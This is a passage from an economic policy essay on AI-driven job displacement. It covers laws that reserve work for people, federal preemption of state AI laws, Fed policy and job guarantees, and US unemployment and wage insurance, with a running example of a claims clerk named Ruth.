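Growers had found other ways to adjust. California's tomato growers had hardly used the mechanical harvester before 1964, but by the end of the decade it picked nearly all the state's tomatoes for canning. Where no good machine existed, as with asparagus and strawberries, growers planted less. The law had an effect, but not the one its supporters intended. The harvester had already been invented, and growers needed only a reason to buy it. Many AI programs are in much the same position today.

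Dismissal rules can have a similar effect. Between the 1970s and 1990s, courts in many US states made it easier for workers to sue over unfair dismissal. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found in 2007 that factories in those states then used more capital per worker and became less productive overall. Puzzlingly, employment also grew strongly after the change, so their results don't show that protecting workers from dismissal reduces employment.

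Where dismissal rules protect jobs, they mostly protect the people who already have them. Ruth checks about 9,000 forms a year, so a program that saves $1 a form saves $9,000 a year. If dismissing her cost the insurer $20,000, the savings would take more than two years to cover it. The insurer might prefer to keep her until she left and then not replace her. This matches what happened in German factories, where the loss fell on young people who were never hired.

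Protection also depends on which reasons for dismissal the law accepts. French law accepts technological change, but the employer must first try to retrain the worker or find her another post. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone when a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. A worker replaced by AI is therefore much better protected if a tribunal treats adopting AI as the employer's own choice rather than as a change in circumstances.

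### Laws that reserve work for people

Some laws forbid replacement rather than making it more expensive. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Legislators cited the risk of fire, but station owners also wanted protection from a competitor who was undercutting them with self-service. The ban has kept thousands of attendants in work long after almost every other state allowed self-service. Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that such bans added a few cents to the price of a gallon. New Jersey's drivers buy roughly 4 billion gallons a year, so an extra 4 cents a gallon would cost them $160 million. If the ban preserves 10,000 jobs, that is $16,000 a year for each one, and most of the jobs are poorly paid. The ban has lasted partly because the work can't move abroad, although a few drivers near the border can fill up in another state.

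Illinois limited the use of AI in therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use it for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, keeping records. Nobody may use it to make treatment decisions or talk to patients as a therapist would, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law's main purpose is to protect patients, but it also reserves the core of a therapist's job for people. It disadvantages patients who can't find or afford a therapist. In a trial at Dartmouth College that year, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among people who used a chatbot built for therapy. The trial compared them with people on a waiting list, so it shows that the chatbot was better than no treatment but doesn't show whether it was as good as a therapist.

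The maker of Ash, a therapy app, blocked users in Illinois, but people there can still describe their problems to a general-purpose chatbot not marketed as therapy. The state has done more to protect therapists from one kind of competitor than to keep residents from relying on AI.

Other states require a person to handle one step in a process. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other licensed health professional to make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. A similar rule for Ruth's insurer would preserve only some of her work. If the insurer denied a tenth of claims, a person would have to look at about 900 of Ruth's 9,000 forms a year, and the program could approve the rest. The reviews might also be very quick. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denied claims.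 A stricter rule could set a minimum time for each review, which would preserve more jobs but raise premiums. Requiring reviewers to hold a state licence makes it harder to send the work abroad, but it would exclude Ruth, who doesn't have one.

New York went further for its own employees with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. The law regulates automated decision-making by state agencies and bars them from using it in ways that cause state workers to lose their jobs. Agencies can't move to another state to escape the rule, and they have no competitors to undercut them. Taxpayers pay for any savings the agencies give up.

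Dockworkers have won limits on automation without a law. In October 2024 a strike by the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract that followed raised wages by about 62 percent over six years, kept a ban on fully automated equipment and guaranteed staffing for new semi-automated equipment. It runs until September 2030. The cost to shippers is uncertain, partly because automation has not always made ports faster. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that all ten of the largest US container ports used some automation and that the effects varied.

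In 1960, West Coast dockworkers accepted new machinery in return for a fund of about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed the earnings of those who stayed. Unlike the 2024 agreement, which tries to preserve the jobs themselves, the 1960 agreement gave existing workers a share of the savings.

Both unions could bargain hard because cargo is difficult to redirect. A container bound for Chicago can go through Montreal or Los Angeles, but most goods for New York have to arrive nearby. A ship that can't unload also loses money every day. If Ruth and her colleagues went on strike, the insurer could send their forms to the program they were striking against, or to another office, the same morning.

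### Federal efforts to override state laws

States can write such rules only where federal law allows them to. It allows few state rules on unions in private firms, because courts have held that the National Labor Relations Act displaces most state law on organizing there. The Economic Policy Institute's main remedy therefore requires Congress to act. States have more freedom to regulate AI, at least for now, but federal preemption (federal law overriding state law) was described in the institute's webinar as the biggest concern for them.

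Congress has so far refused to ban the enforcement of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from that year's budget bill. By November Republicans were looking for another way to pass one, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

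The Federal Trade Commission followed on July 1 with a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

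Many states have kept regulating AI despite President Trump's attempt to stop them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). But federal pressure can weaken state laws even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any judge had decided the cases, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice.

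Several members of Congress have proposed narrower overrides. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

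The FRONTIER Act would leave most job protections alone. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, so California could keep requiring a doctor to review denied care. In November Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Unions want the same thing. In a letter to Congress, the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO and others say a federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

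Trahan's party will control the House from January, so a broad override is less likely in the next Congress. The White House's wording would be much riskier for laws that preserve jobs. An insurer could easily describe a human-review rule as an undue burden, because the rule works by making the insurer pay for workers it would rather not employ.

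## Whether government spending and interest rates can maintain full employment

Labour laws and taxes on automation affect whether an employer replaces a particular worker. If Ruth, the claims clerk, loses her job anyway, her chances of finding another depend partly on how much everyone else is spending. Many economists argue that a country can adopt much labour-saving technology without lasting unemployment, as long as total spending keeps pace with what the country can produce. Congress can increase spending by cutting taxes or buying more itself, and the Federal Reserve can do so by lowering interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow for a house or a new shop.

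### How fast spending has to grow

If output per hour of work rises 4 percent in a year and people buy no more than before, employers need about 4 percent less labour. They keep the same staff only if customers buy the extra output. When the labour force is growing, customers also have to buy what the newcomers could produce. Unemployment therefore stays the same when

growth in spending = growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − fall in average hours

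If productivity grows 4 percent, the labour force grows 0.5 percent and hours don't change, inflation-adjusted spending has to grow about 4.5 percent to maintain full employment.

Suppose it grows only 2.5 percent. In a labour force of 170 million with 4 percent unemployment, 163.2 million people have jobs. A year later employers need only 160.8 million workers, while the labour force has grown to 170.9 million. About 10 million people are out of work, and the unemployment rate has risen from 4 to 5.9 percent.

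Unemployment would probably rise by less at first, because employers often cut hours before they cut jobs, and some people who lose work stop looking for it. The economist Arthur Okun's rule of thumb implies that unemployment rises by about one percentage point when economic growth is two points below the rate needed to keep unemployment steady.

A shrinking labour force makes full employment easier to maintain. The US labour force fell by about 0.6 percent over the past year, so if productivity grew 2.5 percent, spending had to grow only 1.9 percent to keep unemployment from rising. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh put economic growth at 2.4 percent for the first half of 2026 and probably above 3 percent for the third quarter (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, October 2026). This helps explain how unemployment stayed near 4 percent while employers added few jobs.

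The formula is true by definition, because output equals hours worked times output per hour, but it doesn't show that firms will meet extra spending by hiring people. If they use software instead, as Ruth's old insurer could, productivity rises too, and full employment requires even more spending. The argument works only if enough of what people buy with the extra money still takes human work.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

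Congress first studied the problem in 1955, when a subcommittee under Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, held nine days of hearings on automation. Witnesses described computers that could process insurance claims (Frazier, 2025, *Lessons From 1955*). The subcommittee mainly recommended keeping the economy prosperous so that displaced workers could find other jobs.

The economy did not prosper enough over the next eight years. Unemployment averaged 2.9 percent in 1953, but it was higher at the peak of each later boom and averaged 5.7 percent in 1963. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public.

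Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that automation had reduced the demand for people with little education, so a tax cut would create shortages of skilled workers before it helped the unskilled. Commentary's *Automation and the State* made a similar case, pointing out that output had grown by as much as 6 percent a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The president's Council of Economic Advisers thought total spending was too low. If the Council was right, a large tax cut would put even the least educated back to work.

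In February 1964, Congress passed the tax cut, which lowered the top income tax rate from 91 to 70 percent and the bottom rate from 20 to 14 percent. The cut was worth a little under 2 percent of the economy each year. That August, Congress also created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. Unemployment fell from about 5 percent that month to 3.8 percent in February 1966, when the commission reported, according to the Conversable Economist (2014).

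In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the rise in unemployment between 1953 and 1960 on "passive public policy". Output had grown only 2.4 percent a year in that period, less than half as fast as in the previous six years, while the labour force had grown faster than before. The commission calculated that unemployment would not have risen if output had grown 0.4 percentage points faster each year.

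The best evidence against Killingsworth was that unemployment fell most among the least educated. In 1965, it fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with the workers employers like best at the front. Education and technology affect a person's place in the queue, while total spending affects how far down the queue employers hire. When employers have many applicants, they may ask for a diploma that the job doesn't require.

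Displaced workers could fare badly even when unemployment was low. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, because farm productivity grew about four times as fast as output. Many of those who left had little schooling and faced racial discrimination, and the commission wrote that they "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

### What the Vietnam War changes

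Military spending makes it harder to tell how much the tax cut achieved. The cut raised workers' take-home pay in March 1964, and the large build-up in Vietnam began in the summer of 1965. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent in February 1964 to 4.4 percent in July 1965, then to 3.8 percent in February 1966. About 1 point of the 1.6-point fall therefore came before the war could have had much effect.

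The war is a smaller problem for the broader argument about demand, because military orders are also spending, and the factories that filled them hired people whom Killingsworth had expected to be hard to employ. The draft is harder to reconcile with that argument, because it lowered unemployment without creating civilian jobs. It took several hundred thousand young men out of the civilian labour force and led others to stay in college.

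Spending kept rising after workers became scarce, and inflation rose from 1.6 percent in 1965 to 5.5 percent in 1969. In 1975, after a jump in oil prices, unemployment averaged 8.5 percent while inflation was about 9 percent. The commission had written that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, not technology. It was right that technology was not to blame, since productivity growth had slowed by then. But the policy that worked in 1964 was not available in 1975, because more spending would have made inflation worse.

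Conditions in 1964 were also easier than they are now. Inflation was a little over 1 percent then and is above 3 percent now, and the federal deficit was about 1 percent of GDP, compared with about 6 percent recently. The 1960s episode is good evidence that people can blame automation for unemployment caused by weak spending, but it is weaker evidence about a much faster technology. The commission expected output per hour to grow about 2.8 percent a year, and it based its confidence partly on the judgement that no sharp break in technical progress had occurred or was likely within ten years.

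### When more spending brings inflation

Fed governor Lisa Cook thinks AI could cause unemployment that lower interest rates would not reduce. In February, she told business economists that in a productivity boom, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack" (Cook 2026, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*).

Suppose that productivity again grows 4 percent and the labour force 0.5 percent, but spending grows only 3.5 percent, which would still be fast by recent standards. Unemployment rises by about a point. If the people who lost their jobs could do the work that more spending would create, the economy could have grown 4.5 percent, so it has a point of slack. If they couldn't, the economy is already producing all it can. In that case, when the Fed cuts rates, people order new houses and builders compete for electricians who are already busy,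 which raises house prices and leaves Ruth out of work.

Cook concluded that the Fed would have to trade off unemployment against inflation, and that education and workforce programmes might help displaced workers in a more targeted way.

But economists have mistaken slack for structural unemployment before, as Killingsworth did in 1963. In the mid-1990s, many thought inflation would accelerate if unemployment fell below 5.5 or 6 percent. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan suspected that computers were raising productivity and resisted calls to raise rates early. Unemployment fell to 4 percent by 2000, and inflation excluding food and energy stayed below 3 percent. If the Fed had followed the standard estimates, it would have needlessly kept more than a million people out of work.

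Job vacancies can help show whether unemployment comes from weak spending or from displaced workers lacking the right skills. Employers advertise few jobs of any kind when spending is weak, but if skills are the problem, vacancies stay high as unemployment rises, and pay climbs in occupations that are short of workers. A real episode would probably involve both, because people who lose their jobs also spend less.

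The figures arrive late, though, and economists revise them. In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (2026), John Williams, who heads the New York Fed, called recognizing structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges for policymakers. The Fed can measure how much the economy produces, but officials "can only infer" how much it could produce, as Warsh said in his August speech *In Our Time* (2026). If AI changes that capacity every few months, those inferences will become less accurate when the Fed needs them most.

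### The Fed's three scenarios

On November 16, 2026, Warsh described three ways AI might affect the economy. He called AI "super intelligence" or "SI" because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use that name. The name also covers today's AI programs, unlike the researchers' term "superintelligence".

Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes three possible outcomes. In the best one, AI raises productivity, workers and owners share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. In a less favourable one, growth is still above its long-run average, but unemployment rises because workers displaced by automation can't easily move to other jobs. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, the economy slows, and unemployment rises more noticeably. The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity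 gains.

The Fed could do least about the second scenario, the one Cook described. The third is closer to an ordinary slump, which lower interest rates and tax cuts can shorten. In that case, people would lose their jobs because AI had done less than investors expected, so a law that slowed automation would not save those jobs.

Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that one of the many other possible outcomes would probably prove more accurate (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). A task force on productivity and jobs is studying the longer-term questions. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. All three have ties to companies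 that build or finance AI, which is a reason to check their recommendations. Warsh has said that those recommendations will not affect current interest-rate decisions.

For now, the Fed's main worry is inflation. In September it raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Warsh told reporters that prices had probably risen about 3.6 percent over the year to August, compared with the Fed's goal of 2 percent. Unemployment was about 4.1 percent and job openings were increasing. In October the Fed left rates alone, although Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point rise, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Inflation then accelerated, and many members of the rate-setting committee signalled support for further increases, including in December, AP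 (2026) reported.

Many Fed officials blame some of the inflation on the construction of AI data centres, which has increased demand for chips, electricity and copper. Inquisitr noted that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Warsh has long argued that AI will hold prices down by raising productivity, and he did not mention inflation in the November speech. Both views could be correct, because companies buy servers before they get any extra output from them.

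The neutral rate is the interest rate that keeps the economy at full employment without raising inflation. Cook thinks AI investment may have pushed it up for now. It could fall later, once the productivity gains arrive or if well-off people, who spend less of each extra dollar, receive a larger share of income. Workers could be hurt if large layoffs began while inflation was still above 3 percent, because the Fed might have to keep rates high even if the layoffs were creating slack.

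### Interest rates and the choice to automate

Interest rates can also change how much firms automate. Suppose a machine costs $1 million, lasts indefinitely and saves $70,000 a year in wages. If a firm borrows the full price at 8 percent, it would pay $80,000 a year in interest, so it is better off keeping its workers. At 6 percent, it would pay $60,000, so it buys the machine.

*Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), by Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf, models an economy in which firms can choose between workers and machines. In most models, lower interest rates lead people to spend more and firms to hire more. In this one, firms may meet the extra demand with machines, so output rises while employment and inflation change little.

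In Fornaro and Wolf's model, when machines become able to do more tasks, unemployment can persist unless governments or central banks also support spending. A small cut in interest rates might mainly lead firms to buy machines. Fornaro and Wolf did not conclude that rates should stay high, but it could take a larger stimulus to create jobs.

The model predates ChatGPT, and its mechanism probably matters more for robots than for office software. Software loses value so quickly that interest makes up little of its cost, and a one-percentage-point change in interest rates changes the cost of using it by little more than 1 percent. The Fed therefore couldn't have saved Ruth's job by making the insurer's loan slightly more expensive.

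### Creating jobs directly

Governments can also hire unemployed people, which partly avoids Cook's problem. A rate cut may increase demand for workers who are already scarce, whereas a public employer can design a job for someone like Ruth. The government could raise taxes to pay for these jobs, so that total spending would rise less.

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants full employment to be the main goal if AI eliminates many jobs. In *On AI* (2026), he argues that paying everyone an equal share of AI's gains would leave too little money for creating jobs. He would instead pay for work such as caring for people and helping them get a second chance, and would treat more of the care people already provide as work that deserves pay. Full employment also helps people who already have jobs, because employers that struggle to replace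 staff have to treat them better.

Care is a plausible place to add jobs, since many people want a person to look after them and can't afford as much help as they need. Legislators can also create demand for carers and teachers by setting minimum staffing levels, as Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* recommends. But in 2025 Congress blocked, until 2034, a federal rule that would have required nursing homes to employ more nurses and aides. It did so in the same act that restored the full tax deduction for equipment. Nursing homes had objected that they couldn't afford or find the staff.

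Sperling cites the New Deal as a precedent. Unemployment was 24.9 percent in 1933, and aides told Franklin Roosevelt that sending people money could cost much less than employing them. Roosevelt chose jobs anyway, arguing that people needed self-respect as well as food. According to Sperling, participants in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which put young men to work in forests and parks, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. That is encouraging for young people who can't get a first job, but it is little evidence of how a public job would affect a fifty-year-old clerk.

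The 1966 commission wanted a permanent jobs programme for the people employers hire last. It proposed spending $2 billion on about 500,000 jobs, or $4,000 a job, which is roughly $40,000 in today's money. It estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with relatively few skills. Congress eventually funded public jobs, which peaked at about 750,000 in 1978, and ended them in 1981. Some local governments had used the money to pay people they would have employed anyway, so the funding created fewer jobs than it paid for.

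### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee goes further by promising public work to anyone who wants it. In 2021, Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a House resolution declaring that the federal government has a duty to provide one, and she has since reintroduced it. The resolution is a statement of principle and provides no money, so it would not create any jobs.

In the Humphrey–Hawkins Act of 1978, Congress set a goal of 4 percent unemployment within five years, after removing an earlier version's guarantee of public jobs. Unemployment averaged 9.6 percent in 1983, mainly because the Fed had raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. The goal did nothing to prevent those rate increases.

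An Austrian experiment is more encouraging. In 2020 the public employment service in Lower Austria offered a job to everyone in the town of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for a year or more. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the offer nearly eliminated long-term unemployment there, improved participants' well-being, and cost about as much per person as leaving them unemployed. But only around a hundred people took part, and Austria's benefits are generous. In the United States, where many jobless people receive little or nothing, the government would save less on benefits by employing them.

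Cost is the most obvious objection to doing this nationally. At $75,000 a job, offsetting a one-point rise in unemployment would cost about $128 billion a year. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range, hiring everyone affected would cost about $765 billion a year, or between 2 and 3 percent of GDP. The net cost would be lower, because the workers would pay taxes and draw fewer benefits, but it would still be far more than the AI tax in Casar's bill would raise at its starting rates.

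A job guarantee could also attract people who already have jobs. If it paid $20 an hour with health insurance, someone earning $15 without insurance would have good reason to switch. Employers would have to match the offer or lose staff, so the guarantee would work like a higher minimum wage. Supporters see this as an advantage, but it makes the program's cost hard to predict, and employers who can't match the offer might automate instead.

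Displaced workers may also lack the skills for jobs that pay what they used to earn. Ruth could learn to be a home care aide in weeks, but aides typically earn about $17 an hour and she used to earn $30. If the government paid her $30, it would have to pay other aides the same or explain why it didn't, and private agencies would struggle to keep their aides. She could earn her old wage as a nurse, but only after years of training. A country could therefore reach full employment while many displaced office workers still earned much less than before.

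The right kind of job for the government to create also depends on how long the unemployment will last. In the winter of 1933–34, the Civil Works Administration hired about 4 million people in two months, mostly to build and repair things like roads and schools. Governments can finish such projects and let the workers go when private hiring recovers, but they can't end care jobs this way because the patients still need care. Care jobs make more sense if AI permanently lowers the demand for office workers, and legislators may not know for years whether it has.

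If machines could eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people, extra spending and low interest rates would mostly lead businesses to buy more machines. The government could still employ people, because it doesn't have to make a profit from their work. Those jobs would depend on whether voters were willing to keep paying for work that a machine could do.

### Which measures need a vote

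Congress controls most of these measures, but not all of them need a new law:

| Measure | Who decides | New vote of Congress? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rates | The Fed | No |
| Existing unemployment benefits, and lower tax bills when incomes fall | Current law, automatically | No |
| Tax cuts and extra federal spending | Congress and the president | Yes |
| A national public jobs programme | Congress and the president | Yes, and usually again each year to fund it |
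| Minimum staffing in care and schools | Mostly states, or federal agencies under existing law | Not always |
| The job-guarantee resolution | The House alone | Yes, but it would bind nobody |

Tax and spending bills can be easier to pass than labour laws. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can approve many of them with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, as it did with the 2025 act. States can pay for public jobs too, but nearly all of them have to balance their budgets, so they tend to cut spending just when unemployment rises.

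Even a popular measure can take a long time to pass. President Kennedy asked for a tax cut in January 1963, and it became law thirteen months later. Congress acted faster in March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy at once, and passed about $2 trillion of relief within weeks. If AI eliminates office jobs gradually, the losses in any one month may not be alarming enough to make Congress act quickly.

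Congress could reduce the delay by passing a law in advance that starts tax cuts or hiring grants when unemployment reaches a set level. Cook's objection applies here too, because the unemployment rate alone doesn't show whether the economy lacks spending or workers lack the right skills. The law could also use job vacancies, cutting taxes if unemployment rose and vacancies fell, and funding training and public jobs if both rose.

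## Who bears the loss when jobs go

Full employment would help Ruth, the claims clerk, find another job, but she would still lose several months' pay and then earn a quarter less than before. Workers lose much more from a layoff in some countries than in others, even when the layoffs are similar.

### The same layoff in seven countries

*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) uses government records to follow laid-off workers in seven European countries, mostly from the 1990s to the 2010s. Earlier studies had used such different definitions that their estimates of the loss in France alone ranged from 16 to 36 percent of earnings. Bertheau and colleagues applied the same rules in every country. They selected workers aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with an employer and left in a year when their workplace shed 30 percent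 or more of its staff. A layoff that large is unlikely to reflect one person's performance. They matched each worker with someone who had not lost a job this way and who was of the same sex, in the same industry, and of similar age and pay. They then compared the two workers' earnings over the next five years, counting people without work as earning nothing.

| Country | Earnings lost after one year | Earnings lost after five years | Fall in the share with a job after five years | Pay cut for those with a job after five years |
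| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points | 4% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points | 8% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points | 7% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points | 12% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points | 5% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points | 7% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points | 17% |

Most of the gap between northern and southern Europe comes from whether people find new work. Portuguese workers who found new jobs took a pay cut of about 5 percent, only slightly more than Danish workers did, but far fewer of them found one. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, about three-quarters or more of the fall in employment came from people who never worked again during the study, and women were more likely than men to be among them. When pay fell, it was often because people had moved to an employer that paid all its staff less.

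These figures leave out benefits and the earnings of relatives. Bedük, Fasang and colleagues (2025) found that a job loss cut household income in the first year by 17 percent in Britain but only 5 to 6 percent in Denmark, Finland and Germany. In all four countries, new jobs replaced more of the lost income than the state or the family did.

Bertheau and colleagues found that workers' age, sex and previous employers explained little of the difference between countries. They also looked at policies, and reported on VoxEU that losses were smaller where governments spent a larger share of their labour-market budget on "active" programmes, such as training and help with finding work, rather than on benefits. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, workers' losses after three years were about 5 points smaller. Dismissal rules and union coverage did not reliably predict losses.

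On its own, the share spent on active programmes accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in losses between countries and years. Policy may not have caused that variation, because a government in a slump pays out more in benefits, which lowers the active share when laid-off workers are struggling. Bertheau and colleagues found the same pattern within countries over time after adjusting for unemployment, which makes this explanation less likely, but they called the result descriptive. If it does reflect cause and effect, it is bad news for Americans, whose government spends far less on such programmes than Denmark's.

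American workers lose much more from a layoff when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men laid off from long-held jobs lost 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings over the following two decades if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 percent. AI layoffs during a recession could therefore cost workers about twice as much as the same layoffs in a good year.

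### What American unemployment insurance covers

States fund unemployment insurance mainly through a payroll tax on employers, which in some states applies to only the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. To qualify, people must have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over about a year, and be looking for work. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but the limit is 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina and 30 in Massachusetts. Congress has added temporary extensions nine times.

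Weekly unemployment payments vary as much as duration does. Ohio pays half of a worker's old wage up to a cap, so Ruth, who earned $1,200 a week, would get about $600. Florida would pay her at most $275. Many states cut benefits after the 2007–09 recession because their unemployment funds had run low. AI could also drain these funds, because an employer that replaces clerks with software pays less payroll tax just as more people claim benefits.

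Unemployment insurance leaves out many of the people most exposed to AI. Freelancers and gig workers usually don't qualify because no employer has paid unemployment tax for them. Graduates looking for a first job get nothing because they have no earnings record, even though AI so far seems to have reduced hiring of young people more than it has caused layoffs. According to Equitable Growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2022 that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, often because they were confused about the rules.

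Losing a job can also mean losing health insurance. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, in a column on ArcaMax, calls this the main obstacle to a proper programme for long-term unemployment. Laid-off workers can usually stay on their employer's plan for a time if they pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. Family premiums averaged almost $27,000 in 2025, or about $2,250 a month, compared with Ruth's unemployment benefit of about $2,600 a month. People with low enough incomes can turn to Medicaid, but from January 2027 most adults covered through its expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering.

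### The programme Congress let lapse

Congress has tried giving extra help to workers who lose their jobs for a particular reason. In 1962 it created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people whose jobs went to imports. The programme paid for training and longer income support while people trained. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. The rules were so strict at first that no worker qualified until 1969.

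Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, but the programme still reached few people during the surge in Chinese imports after 2000. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that where imports rose by an extra $1,000 per worker, government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents of that, far less than medical benefits, pensions and disability payments.

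Workers who did get help seem to have benefited. In a 2018 study, Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers with and without help, which was possible because applications were assigned almost at random to officials, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though by the end of that period their yearly earnings were no higher. A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor found instead that participants earned less than other unemployed people even in the fourth year. Hyman's result is more convincing, because people who chose to enter the programme may have had worse prospects to begin with.

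The programme's legal authority expired on July 1, 2022, without a vote to abolish it, and the Department of Labor has been unable to approve new groups of workers since then. Many Republicans wanted to renew the programme only if Congress also renewed the president's authority to negotiate trade deals, and Congress renewed neither.

Under an AI version, Ruth would have to prove that she lost her job because of the program. That would be hard to prove, which is a good reason to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case for ordinary unemployment insurance instead of special aid.

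### Insuring the pay cut

Since at least 2001, Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has advocated wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs. A 2015 Brookings release quoted him recommending it to Republicans as "targeted and inexpensive". His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published in October 2026, includes cost estimates.

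In the version that Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed in 2001, the government would pay half of the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 a year, until two years after the layoff. Ruth spends 22 weeks out of work, the first without benefits because Ohio has a waiting week, and then earns $900 a week as a receptionist. Wage insurance on the 2001 terms would add $150 a week. The table shows her income before tax over the two years after her dismissal:

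| Ruth's situation | Two-year income | Share of what she would have earned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She keeps her old job | $124,800 | 100% |
| New job, present law in Ohio | $86,400 | 69% |
| New job, present law in Florida | $77,100 | 62% |
| New job, Ohio, with wage insurance | $98,700 | 79% |
| No new job, present law in Ohio | $15,600 | 13% |
| No new job, Ohio, with wage insurance | $15,600 | 13% |

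Wage insurance would make up about a third of her loss, but only if she found work. It is therefore a good remedy if AI moves people into worse jobs, but a poor one if it leaves them unemployed.

Wage insurance also gives people a reason to take a job quickly, since each week of waiting uses up some of the two years of eligibility. Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers over 50. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that people just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years than people just too young. The savings on unemployment benefits and the extra taxes may have covered the programme's cost. But this incentive would help much less if most employers in a field were cutting staff at once.

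### Longer and larger benefits

The main bill in the Senate, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would strengthen unemployment insurance instead. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, introduced it on October 23. The bill would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). With 52 weeks of benefits, Ruth would receive $31,200 instead of $15,600 if she found no job and her weekly payment stayed the same. At today's unemployment rate of 4 percent, she would not get the full 52 weeks, even if nobody was hiring claims clerks.

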